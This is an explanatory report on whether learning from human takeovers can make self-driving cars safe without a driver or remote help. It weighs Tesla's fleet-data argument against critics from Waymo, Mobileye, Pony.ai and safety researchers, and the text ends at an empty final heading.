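# Can Learning from Human Takeovers Make Self-Driving Cars Safe Without Human Backup?

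## Takeovers, remote help and what full autonomy requires

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Most such cars on sale still need a human at the wheel who watches the road and takes control when the computer gets something wrong. This is called a takeover, and it can leave a detailed record of what the sensors picked up, what the system planned to do, and what the human did instead. Some developers train the next version of their software on these records. They expect failures to become so rare that the car needs no human backup, either in the driver's seat or in a distant control room. Critics doubt that training on these records can achieve this. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to people meaning different things by "no human".

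### Supervised and unsupervised driving

In supervised driving, a human in the car must watch the automated driving and correct it. In unsupervised driving, nobody in the car has that duty, so the riders may be asleep or there may be no riders.

The usual scale for such systems comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, of which the upper four matter here:

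- Level 2: the system steers and controls speed. The driver watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving under the conditions its maker designed it for. A person may look away, but must take over when the system issues a request, usually with several seconds' warning.
- Level 4: the system also copes with its own failures. If it cannot go on, it brings the car to a stop without anyone's help. It still works only within set limits, such as one city, certain roads or fair weather.
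- Level 5: the same as Level 4, but on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human could manage.

A customer who supervises a car is normally using a Level 2 system, while unsupervised driving requires Level 4 or 5. Level 3 fits neither description well, because the person does not have to watch but is still the backup. A system's level describes what the maker intends the finished product to do, so a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 even when a test driver supervises every mile.

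SAE International also holds that no complete set of tests could establish a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level, so a car moves from Level 2 to Level 4 when the company decides to remove the driver. The argument is over what evidence should support that decision.

### One blocked lane

In a hypothetical example, a street has two lanes in the same direction. A road crew has closed the right-hand lane with cones, and some of the cones have fallen over.

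A takeover, which many sources call an "intervention", happens when the driver of a supervised car takes control from the system. For example, the driver may see that the car is not moving out of the right-hand lane, grab the wheel and steer into the open lane. The takeover is critical if the driver had to act to avoid a crash or a serious traffic violation. But the car may only have been slow to merge, and the driver may have lost patience. Telling the two cases apart takes judgement, because nobody sees what the car would have done next.

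Suppose a camera fails just before the cones. A warning lights up, the system switches itself off, and the driver must steer at once. A disengagement is any end of automated driving during a trip, whether the human or the system causes it, so both this shutdown and the driver's grab at the wheel count. The term is broader than "critical takeover", so a company can record many more disengagements than critical takeovers over the same miles.

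Without a driver, the car has to stop short of the cones and send a request to a control room. Someone there looks at the camera images and marks out a path around the closure for the car to drive itself. This is called remote assistance, and SAE International illustrates the term with a nearly identical example. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses this approach. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer requests from the car without monitoring it continuously, and whose advice the system can use or reject. Roadworks are a standard reason for a request. The newsletter Changing Lanes gives the example of a work zone where stray cones leave it unclear which lanes are open. The advice can also be wrong. Autoblog (2021) reported that a Waymo car in a long work zone asked for help and got incorrect guidance, and a roadside crew had to come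 out and finish the trip.

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes over the data link and can overrule the system. Under the SAE definitions, a system that relies even occasionally on a remote human to take over when it fails is Level 3, even if nobody is in the car. A system that only receives advice can be Level 4.

If the link is down or the advice doesn't help, the car must pull over, switch on its hazard lights and stop. A stable stop that the car reaches by itself when it cannot continue is called a minimal risk condition. Some risk can remain, because the SAE definition allows the car to stop in its own traffic lane, which may be harmless on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway.

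In each of these cases, a person or some part of the system noticed the problem, but that does not always happen. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway work zones in April 2026. On May 18, seven more drove into lanes under active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Remote assistance that the car must request gives little protection against this sort of error, because a system that does not recognise a closed lane is unlikely to request help with it. An attentive driver might have noticed the error and taken over, and the takeover would have gone into the training data.

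### How the software learns to drive

Older systems split the work among separate programs that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. Many newer ones use a driving model, a trained neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers train such models.

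Developers usually start with imitation learning, in which the model learns to copy recorded human driving. Given camera images from a thousand approaches to roadworks, it learns to produce the paths the human drivers took. This teaches ordinary driving quickly. Xu and colleagues consider it a good way to start training but a poor guarantee of safety, partly because small errors can carry the car into positions the human drivers never got into, where the model has nothing to copy. Developers therefore add post-training, which trains the model further on selected data or in simulation. Most learning from takeovers happens at this stage.

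Those small errors are also why the type of test matters. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from a recording of a real trip, and the tester compares that path with the one the human drove. The plan never moves a car. In a closed-loop test, on the road or in a simulator, the model's actions determine what it sees next.

A good open-loop score is weak evidence that a model can drive. Suppose the model aims 10 centimetres too far to the right every half second as it passes the cones. In an open-loop test, each frame starts from the human driver's recorded position, so the error stays at 10 centimetres, which looks tolerable. In a closed-loop test the errors add up, and after five seconds the car may be a metre off course and among the cones.

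### From a takeover to an update

The driver who steered around the cones completed the first of six steps in the retraining cycle: driving, recording the takeover, selecting data, retraining the model, testing it, and sending the update to the fleet.

The car then saves a takeover log, which contains the sensor data, the model's plans and the human's driving from just before and after the takeover. Xu and colleagues list other events worth recording, including hard braking, sharp turns, near misses and moments when the car's perception results disagree. In their scheme, the car discards poor or redundant data, removes as much information identifying people as it can, and uploads the rest in order of priority.

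Selection comes next, because most recorded driving teaches a trained model almost nothing. The survey condenses common practice into a score for each recorded scenario *s*:

V(s) = w_r · R(s) + w_u · U(s) + w_d · D(s)

R is how dangerous the scenario was, U is how uncertain the current model is about it, and D is how far it lies from the existing training data. The weights w set how much each part counts. A scenario's score changes as the model improves. Once the model handles toppled cones with confidence, U falls and another clip of toppled cones is worth little. Clips from the long tail, the very many kinds of driving situation that are each very rare, stay valuable, but they come in slowly because the situations are so rare.

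Engineers then retrain the model on the selected logs and check it against a fixed set of recorded cases and in closed-loop tests. They look for regressions as well as improvements, because a network can lose old skills when it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, an update that improves how the car handles roadworks may make its left turns worse. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend sending an update to a few cars or one region first, monitoring the safety figures, and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

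Once an update reaches the whole fleet, one driver's correction on one street can change how every car behaves. Waymo (2023) advertised the same ability to learn from events across its fleet. But companies differ in emphasis. Based on public descriptions, Xu and colleagues contrast Waymo, which tries to demonstrate safety in simulation before it deploys, with Tesla, which relies on data from its customers' cars and on frequent updates. Tesla's approach is closer to the idea this report examines, and the size of its fleet is a large part of the appeal.

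### How often humans crash

Judging whether a car is safe without a driver requires a benchmark, usually the record of human drivers. The best recent US figures come from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles in 2024. Dividing that distance by the number of events gives the average miles between them. The last column shows the same distance divided by the number of vehicles involved, which the National Safety Council, a US safety charity, lists from NHTSA data.

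| Event, US, 2024 | Number | Miles per event | Miles per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| Injury crash | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million | 1.07 million |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 90.8 million | 59.2 million |
| Death | 39,254 | 83.9 million | – |

The last column is usually the fairer comparison for a single fleet, because a collision between two cars counts as one crash in the national total but goes on both cars' records. A company that compared its own crashes per mile with the 533,000 figure would make its cars look worse than they are.

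The death rate has fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, or one per 98 million, though the first half of a year tends to be safer than the second.

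These averages cover every kind of vehicle and road, and they include drunk drivers. In 2024, 30 percent of deaths occurred in crashes where at least one driver or motorcyclist was over the standard alcohol limit, so matching the average is a lower bar than matching a sober, attentive person. Death rates also vary by state. The estimated rate for 2025 was 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico, so a fleet that works in one city should be compared with the benchmark for that city.

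Drivers never report many minor crashes to the police. In explaining its safety statistics, Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of crashes with injuries go unreported. Applying these shares to the 2024 counts gives about 13.7 million crashes, or one every 240,000 miles. The National Safety Council estimates a similar total, 13.1 million. An automated car whose sensors register every scrape will compare badly with human drivers unless the human figure includes unreported scrapes.

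Tesla avoids part of this problem by comparing its "major collisions" with crashes serious enough for a passenger vehicle to need towing. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) estimates 2.88 million crashes in roughly that class, including those in which police recorded any injury to, or the death of, a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist. That is one per 1.14 million miles, about half the rate of police-reported crashes in general. Any claim that a system is several times safer than a human depends on which of these baselines it uses.

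### Three claims

People who say that learning from takeovers will make cars autonomous may mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. Learning from takeovers lowers failure rates.
2. It lowers them enough to remove the driver.
3. It lowers them enough to remove the remote staff too.

Developers can check whether failure rates fall by tracking miles between failures, the average distance between events of a specified kind, across software versions. An increase does not prove that better training was the cause, because new sensors, a larger network or a shift towards easier roads can also raise the figure.

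Miles between critical takeovers do not directly show whether a car is safe enough to drive without a human. If a car needs one critical takeover every 10,000 miles, and each would otherwise have ended in a police-reported crash, the car alone would crash about 30 times as often as the average vehicle. If only one in ten would have ended that way, it would crash about three times as often. Nobody can observe the true share while drivers keep stepping in, and it cannot be worked out from a supervised car's crash record, which reflects the human and the system together. Safety also depends on how the car fails. A Level 4 car may fairly often meet situations it cannot handle and still be safe, provided it recognises them and stops somewhere sensible.

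Removing the remote staff is harder still. The SAE levels do not capture this difference, because a Level 4 car may receive advice every day or never. Waymo's cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for its 3,000 vehicles. Without remote help, a car that stops at a confusing row of cones must find its own way through or wait for a crew. Waymo reported driving four million miles a week at that time, so one unresolved stop per 10,000 miles would strand 400 cars a week. Even if none of them hit anything, some would block a lane, a junction or an ambulance.

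## The case that learning from takeovers is enough

Tesla makes this case more openly than any other company. Its customers pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches. Tesla has not published the argument as a series of steps. But statements by Elon Musk, its chief executive, and Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI work, fit together as five premises:

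1. When a driver takes over, the system has failed or was about to fail.
2. Retraining on the takeover log fixes that failure and others like it.
3. A large fleet meets even rare events often, so its logs come to include them.
4. A general driving model carries what it has learned into situations that no car has recorded.
5. Once the average distance between critical takeovers exceeds the average distance between human collisions, the car is safe enough to drive alone.

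If all five steps are true, enough supervised driving will produce a car that needs no driver. The argument covers only the person in the car, so a company could accept every step and still keep a control room.

### Why a takeover is useful data

A takeover log records good driving, as ordinary driving logs do, but it also records where the model was going wrong. Tesla also gets its supervision from paying customers, while a company with a test fleet has to pay its drivers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, reports 1.74 million active subscriptions, a count that includes people who bought the feature outright.

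Elluswamy credits this kind of training with making the cars safer. *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a blog post by the vendor BASENOR, reports that he wrote that cars using FSD travel twice as far between collisions as manually driven ones. The post attributes the gap to training on more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving, with the hard cases picked out and learned again. But those cars had drivers watching them, and Tesla's own *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the company's low collision rates.

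Fixing recorded failures one by one would never eliminate them all, because the long tail of rare situations keeps producing new ones. The argument therefore depends on the model generalising. In an older system, a rule for toppled cones covered little else. A driving model uses many of the same weights in every situation, so training on cones may also improve how it handles fallen barrels or a mattress in the road. Tesla's dossier describes collision avoidance and anticipation as properties that emerge when the network learns to imitate good human driving.

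Even Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor and a frequent critic, grants part of this argument. In *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), he points out that the best human drivers have not met every possible situation either, yet can deal safely with a wide range of them. He questions whether Tesla can tell when its software has reached that level.

### The fleet arithmetic

Tesla's FSD mileage has grown quickly. Teslarati (2026) published figures from the Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt showing about 6 million miles in 2021, 670 million in 2023 and 4.25 billion in 2025. The cumulative total rose from 10 billion in early May 2026 to more than 18 billion by late November, an average of about 39 million miles a day. Nearly 40 percent of the November total was on city roads, according to ITBear's *特斯拉FSD累计行驶超180亿英里 城市道路占近四成* (2026). Tesla's dossier equates a human lifetime of driving with roughly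 a million miles, so the fleet covered more than 35 lifetimes of driving a day.

If an event occurs once every *m* miles on average, a fleet that drives *M* miles a day should encounter it *M/m* times a day. The table applies this to Tesla's current pace and to the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026.

| Average distance between events | Tesla, 39 million miles a day | Waymo, 4 million miles a week |
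|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 4 a day | one every 2.5 weeks |
| 100 million miles | one every 2.6 days | one every 6 months |
| 1 billion miles | one every 26 days | one every 5 years |
| 10 billion miles | one every 8 months | one every 48 years |

Most people will never see an event that happens once in 10 million miles, but Tesla's cars should encounter one about four times a day. If the cars saved each example, Tesla would have over a hundred within a month.

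That condition matters because the table counts every encounter, whether or not the car logs it. A car that passes a rare hazard without trouble may save no data. The arithmetic also holds only if FSD miles are a fair sample of all driving. If owners switch the system off in snow, the fleet will encounter snow hazards less often than the table suggests.

### Learning while a human drives

Takeovers can happen only while the system is driving, but the driving model can also run in the background while a human drives. It plans a path from the same camera images, and the car doesn't follow that path. Tesla calls this shadow mode. Software compares the plan with what the driver does over the next few seconds and saves a clip if the two differ by more than a set amount. If the driver moves left well before reaching traffic cones that the model planned to drive into, the car records the failure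 without a takeover and without putting anyone at risk.

Data from manual driving could add many miles. Tesla says its manually driven US cars cover over 30 billion miles a year, or about 82 million a day, roughly twice the current FSD pace. These miles include trips on which owners chose not to use FSD, which may be the trips the model most needs to learn from. Musk told investors in April 2019 that customers were training the network whether or not Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, was switched on.

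Disagreements are a noisier signal than takeovers, though. A driver who pulls into a petrol station or runs a red light departs from the model's plan. A person or another program then has to work out whether the driver or the model was wrong.

Some recording triggers do not depend on the driver. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, told a computer vision conference in June 2021 that engineers had written 221 of them to help train a network to measure the distance and speed of other vehicles without radar. One saved a clip when the radar and the cameras disagreed, and another when a detected object appeared and disappeared between frames. The team retrained the network on the clips and sent out the new version in shadow mode, repeating the cycle seven times. This is good evidence that fleet data can be used to find and correct perception errors, but choosing what to do at a confusing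 junction is a different kind of problem.

Like Tesla, the Chinese firm Momenta, which supplies driving software to carmakers, sees supervised cars as a route to driverless ones. It describes a strategy of walking on "two legs". Cars that customers supervise provide data for its driverless programme, and the programme develops technology that is then used in customers' cars.

### When the driver can go

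On Tesla's earnings call in October 2024, Elluswamy gave a test for the last step. The software would have to drive more miles between critical interventions than the average human drives between collisions. AllMind's *TSLA Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024) gives the human benchmark as "average human miles per critical intervention, call it collision in that case". Elluswamy said the software should pass it by the second quarter of 2025, and Musk added that this was the company's internal estimate.

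The number usually used for the test, 700,000 miles, comes from Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*, which credits it to NHTSA. Just after the call, Electrek's *Elon Musk just said some wild things about Tesla’s self-driving rollout* (2024) put the human figure at 670,000 miles. Tesla's safety page has since used 660,000 miles per major collision. Counting every police-reported crash, not only the more serious ones, would cut that target by more than half.

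Elluswamy's test is arguably cautious, because it in effect assumes that every critical takeover prevents a collision. Some critical takeovers prevent only a traffic violation, and in other cases another road user would have braked in time. If only one in ten prevented a collision, a car with 700,000 miles between critical takeovers would go about 7 million miles between collisions on its own, leaving aside errors that the driver also missed.

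Passing Elluswamy's test might be enough to remove the driver, but it may not be necessary. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, gives Waymo's 2023 figure as 17,311 miles between interventions, and Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver that year. Electrek suggested that Tesla could run a service confined to one area, with remote help, at 10,000 to 20,000 miles between disengagements.

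### Musk's forecasts

In early 2025, Electrek put Tesla's crowdsourced average at about 500 miles between necessary disengagements. Reaching 700,000 miles would require a 1,400-fold improvement, but Musk was optimistic because of the trend.

On January 13, 2025, Musk praised figures from a website where volunteer owners log their takeovers. Highway miles per critical takeover had risen from 85 on the software's 12.5 versions to 724 on version 13.2. "This is what exponential improvement looks like," Musk wrote. Hetzner reports that the city figure rose only from 21 miles to 40 over the same versions.

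The forecast depends heavily on which of those two series is used. The highway figure grew 8.5-fold in about half a year, and at that pace it would have reached 700,000 miles around August 2026. The city figure, at its own pace, would get there in about 2032. Part of the highway gain came from a change Tesla could make only once, because it had just moved highway driving to the kind of neural network it already used in cities. Hetzner writes that the improvement looks much more linear when counted only from that change.

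As CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) recounts, Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". Musk was joining Tesla supporters who said that Nvidia, the chip company, lacked real-world data after it announced its own work on autonomous driving. Musk had earlier spoken of 6 billion miles, and Electrek treats the new figure as moving the goalposts. TeslaMagz describes the earlier figure as a threshold for regulatory approval, in which case the two figures measure different things.

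The post gave no derivation for the 10-billion-mile figure. Over that distance, a fleet should encounter a once-in-a-billion-miles event about ten times. At the average US fatality rate, about 120 people would die over the same distance. Neither calculation gives a reason to set the threshold at 10 billion miles rather than 5 billion.

Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles in early May 2026. Carscoops found that Tesla's safety page listed 10.03 billion miles, 3.7 billion of them in cities. Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla told FSD testers the fleet was adding 28.8 million miles a day and claimed seven times fewer collisions than the US average. Owners still had to watch the road, and Musk had by then said that unsupervised driving would reach their cars in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

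Lambert (2026) reports the next revision in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, with Elluswamy saying in October that owners would get the software used in Tesla's robotaxis with FSD version 15, around the second quarter of 2027. The robotaxis have driven over 10 million "autonomous" miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised ones.

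The table lists these forecasts with the fleet's mileage when Tesla made them. It also includes an October 2025 forecast that appears in Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. The first mileage figure comes from Tesla (2024), and the tracker result in the first row comes from Fortune (2025).

| Date | Forecast | FSD miles so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Safer than a human by the second quarter of 2025 | 2 billion | Crowdsourced tracker at about 340 miles per critical disengagement in July 2025 |
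| January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas during 2025 | 3 billion | Not available to owners by year-end |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by year-end | 6 billion | Missed |
| January 2026 | About 10 billion miles needed | 7 billion | Passed in May 2026, with owners still supervising |
| Spring 2026 | Owners' cars unsupervised in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest | 10 billion | Replaced in October 2026 |
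| October 2026 | Owners' cars unsupervised around the second quarter of 2027 | over 16 billion | Open |

A missed date does not refute any of the five premises, and after collecting the data Tesla still has to train on it and test the result. But the people who know Tesla's internal figures best have repeatedly expected faster progress than they got, so their confidence is weak evidence for the next date.

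### What the evidence has to decide

All five premises are empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. Whether takeovers mark real failures is partly a matter of judgement, though engineers can replay them in simulation and estimate how many would have ended in a crash. They can test whether retraining works by comparing successive versions on the same roads and checking that the newer ones haven't lost old skills. The encounter rates in the fleet table come from simple division, so the open question is how many of those encounters the cars detect and record.

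Generalisation is harder to test and matters more. A fair test would exclude whole kinds of situation from the training data, then check how the model handles them. A developer can manage with fewer miles than Tesla has if the model does well, but otherwise the fleet has to record almost everything that can go wrong, and even 39 million miles a day may be too few.

The final premise also contains a value judgement, because no measurement can establish that matching the average human driver is good enough. The rest is empirical. The comparison with human collisions is valid only if supervising drivers catch nearly all of the system's dangerous errors, and if the crashes they prevent would have been no worse than human drivers' crashes.

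## The cases that it is not enough

Two groups of critics reject this argument, and they disagree with each other. Waymo, the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai and the Israeli supplier Mobileye believe in driverless cars but doubt that a company can build one by gradually improving a car that a human supervises. The engineers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings and the roboticist Rodney Brooks are more skeptical, and expect driverless fleets to keep needing people however much road data the developers collect.

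### Why other developers reject the gradual route

In January 2021, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told the German magazine Manager Magazin it was "a misconception that you can simply develop a driver-assistance system further" until it jumps to full autonomy (Bloomberg, *Tesla's Autopilot Won't Achieve Full Autonomy, Waymo CEO Says*, 2021). This is the best-known version of the developers' objection. Krafcik also called Tesla's product a "really good driver assistance system" and did not see it as a rival (Shalvey, *Waymo's CEO says Tesla is 'no competitor at all'*, 2021).

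Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, first tried a supervised car. The journalist John Markoff, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2021), reports that around 2014 Google lent the cars to employees for their commutes, and in-car cameras recorded some of the employees climbing into the back seat while the system drove. Google then switched to a slow car with no steering wheel or pedals.

Drivers tend to supervise less well as the car improves, because they have less to do. Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs an autonomy centre at George Mason University, measured brain activity in people driving a simulator for four hours. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that it dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were controlling the car. Inattention is a safety risk, and it also leaves gaps in the data of a company that learns from takeovers, since an error that the driver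 misses produces no takeover log.

Waymo's position has hardly changed since Krafcik left. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls improving a driver-assistance system to reach full autonomy "a false summit".

### Hardware for a car with no backup

When the sun blinds a camera or a computer crashes, the driver of a supervised car can take over, but a driverless car needs backup equipment. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and radar, which tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo's mileage shows that this combination works, but it doesn't prove the company's claim that cameras alone are not enough, because the fleet drove those miles with all three sensors.

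A self-driving car's computers also need a backup. *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model* describes the company's latest robotaxi, in which three Nvidia chips run the main system and a fourth runs a separate one that can keep driving and pull over if the main one fails. Waymo's cars run an independent program that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision.

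Mobileye takes redundancy furthest. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

The appeal is partly mathematical. Suppose a driverless car may miss a serious hazard only once in 100 million hours. Testing a single system to that standard would take hundreds of millions of hours. If two systems each miss a hazard once in 10,000 hours, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do so in the same hour is:

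1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Each system then needs only tens of thousands of hours of test data, the figure given in Mobileye's *True Redundancy*.

The weak point is the assumption that the two systems' errors are independent. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade cameras and lidar together. If one camera error in 100 coincides with an error in the other system, the combined rate rises to one per million hours, 100 times the target. Showing that the errors are independent could take a great deal of driving. The ride would also be less comfortable, because a car that brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle will brake for both systems' false alarms.

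Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings describes a March 2023 crash in which a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' now defunct service, hit the back of an articulated bus. The robotaxi's lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded that reading and estimated the rear's position from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The crash supports Mobileye's reason for keeping the two systems apart.

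### Approving an empty driver's seat

Elluswamy's test for removing the driver is a single number, miles between critical takeovers. Waymo uses a safety case, which its *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) defines as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company decides that a car is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. Under Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a steering committee and a safety board check that the remaining risk stays within preset targets. Mobileye's technology chief, Shalev-Shwartz, and its chief executive, Shashua, also want more than one number. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), they accept that the average time between failures is easy to measure, but they propose a safety design that deals with different kinds of risk separately.

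A company that sets its own targets can set them too low, so a safety case is only as good as its evidence. But unlike Elluswamy's test, a safety case has to cover what the car does when something breaks and nobody steps in.

Waymo also argues that some evidence comes only from driverless trips. A test driver who takes over before the car gets stuck never finds out whether the car would have freed itself. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a process that resembles learning from takeovers, except that software supplies the correction. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in records of driverless trips. Waymo then generates a better manoeuvre for each case, trains the driving model on it and tests the result in simulation.

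According to Waymo, no amount of simulation, manual driving or driving with a test driver can replace the experience of driving without a human backup. That experience may be necessary for later improvements, but it cannot be a requirement for the first driverless trip. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving data in its early years.

### The limits of copying people

In *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Pony.ai's founder and technology chief, Lou Tiancheng, objects to learning from human drivers because they get distracted, impatient and needlessly aggressive, and a model that copies them faithfully will copy those habits.

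His other reason is that people react to how a car drives. In a left turn across traffic, for example, the oncoming driver may slow down or speed up depending on how the turning car moves. Records of human driving show how people respond to human drivers, so once a car drives differently from a human, even if better, developers have to observe how others respond to it.

In a 2026 keynote, which Pony.ai summarises in *From Teaching AI to Working With It*, Lou accepted that human data can quickly bring a system close to human performance. To go further, Pony.ai uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions in a simulated world and earns a reward for driving well. The company admits that if the simulation is inaccurate, the model can end up driving worse than one trained by imitation.

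Pony.ai compares learning from people beyond that point to a top Go player studying amateur games, and says human guidance can then be simply wrong. If so, some takeovers would teach a good model to drive worse. But this is a weaker objection to learning from takeovers than to learning from ordinary driving data, because a model that drives better than its supervisor on average can still be worse at the moment the supervisor grabs the wheel.

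Pony.ai also calls driverless data a "moat", an advantage that rivals cannot match with computing power or supervised miles. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it has driverless data, just as Tesla has an interest in promoting its fleet of supervised cars.

### How Tesla's side answers the developers

Musk defends Tesla's hardware by arguing that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026) contrasts this with Krafcik's newer charge that FSD has a "bad case of myopia". Musk's analogy is a fair reply to the claim that lidar is necessary in principle, but it assumes a network that interprets images about as well as a person does, which Tesla still has to demonstrate.

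*A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, reproduces Tesla's reasons for training one network from camera input to steering. Human values are hard to write down as rules and easier to learn from data. The boundaries between separate perception and planning programs are also hard to define, whereas developers can train a single network as a whole. Waymo has moved part of the way towards this by replacing many specialised programs with fewer, larger models. The two companies are therefore closer on architecture than they were in 2021, although Waymo still insists on the independent check.

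CleanTechnica's *Waymo Boss Takes Shots At Tesla & FSD* (2021) replied more bluntly, likening Krafcik's remark to earlier claims that Tesla's Model 3 would never arrive. That comparison is about Tesla's critics and does not address his argument.

A better reply is that Tesla can move to driverless cars gradually. It can take the driver out of a few cars in one city, give those cars remote help and learn from their miles too, while its customers keep supervising the rest. If that works, Tesla can treat Waymo's point about driverless experience as advice on how to complete the move. The objections about hardware and proof of safety would remain.

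### Why the sceptics expect people to stay

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, starts his argument from the long tail of rare situations, which he also calls heavy because their combined risk stays large. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no winner, because the odds are one in 292 million, and might conclude that there was no grand prize.

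Many rare situations are unusual combinations of common things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding up the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Signs, poles and people all appear in any decent training set, but the right action depends on how they combine, and the number of combinations is practically endless.

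Koopman also doubts that retraining always works. He cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that bad habits are hard to remove from networks trained end to end, though he says the cause is still uncertain. Waymo rejects purely end-to-end design, so this case is better evidence that retraining can fail than that end-to-end learning is to blame. In a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) adds that each software update and each change on the roads may mean that earlier miles no longer count as evidence of safety.

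He thinks an acceptable level of leftover risk is at least a decade away, if companies can reach it at all, which is a weaker claim than saying no amount of data would be enough. He also thinks that until then, robotaxis will need remote assistants outside very restricted settings. Remote assistance works only if the car knows when to ask for help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must then understand the scene, have the time and controls to act, and avoid mistakes that the car cannot catch.

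Cummings, who advised NHTSA on safety, argues that estimating what is probable from training data, as a network does, is no substitute for judgement when information is missing. Her main example is a Cruise robotaxi that turned left across traffic in June 2022. Its path was feasible, but it stopped in the intersection halfway through the turn because it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn. The Prius was going too fast to turn and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both cars. On Ian Krietzberg's podcast she went further, saying companies are "never going to solve" the problem of cars misreading the world.

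The crash shows that one system failed to rule out something physically impossible, but it does not show that every trained system must fail that way. Waymo's check against physical limits targets this sort of error. Cummings also argues that neural networks are unpredictable by design, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice. Developers can remove that randomness from a driving model. She also says a car may behave differently on the same road when the sun is at a different angle, and developers have more trouble fixing that.

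Waymo's cars are already in service, but they still rely on people. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, by Brooks, lists three groups: agents who talk to passengers, staff who send instructions to the cars, and gig workers who do jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but many stopped to ask a human for confirmation. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

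Brooks gives no source when he repeats a belief that robotaxis get help every few miles. If Waymo's cars had sent a request for help every five miles, each of the roughly 70 assistants on duty in February 2026 would have received more than one a minute. So either the cars send requests less often or most requests take only seconds to handle.

Brooks's complaint is partly about the word "driverless." In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would offer free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032. He admits that Waymo's service looks and feels like one, but he does not call it driverless because people advise the cars. The SAE definition of Level 4 allows such advice. Brooks gives Waymo a good chance of succeeding and expects that whether it makes money will depend on how often people intervene.

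### How Tesla's side answers the sceptics

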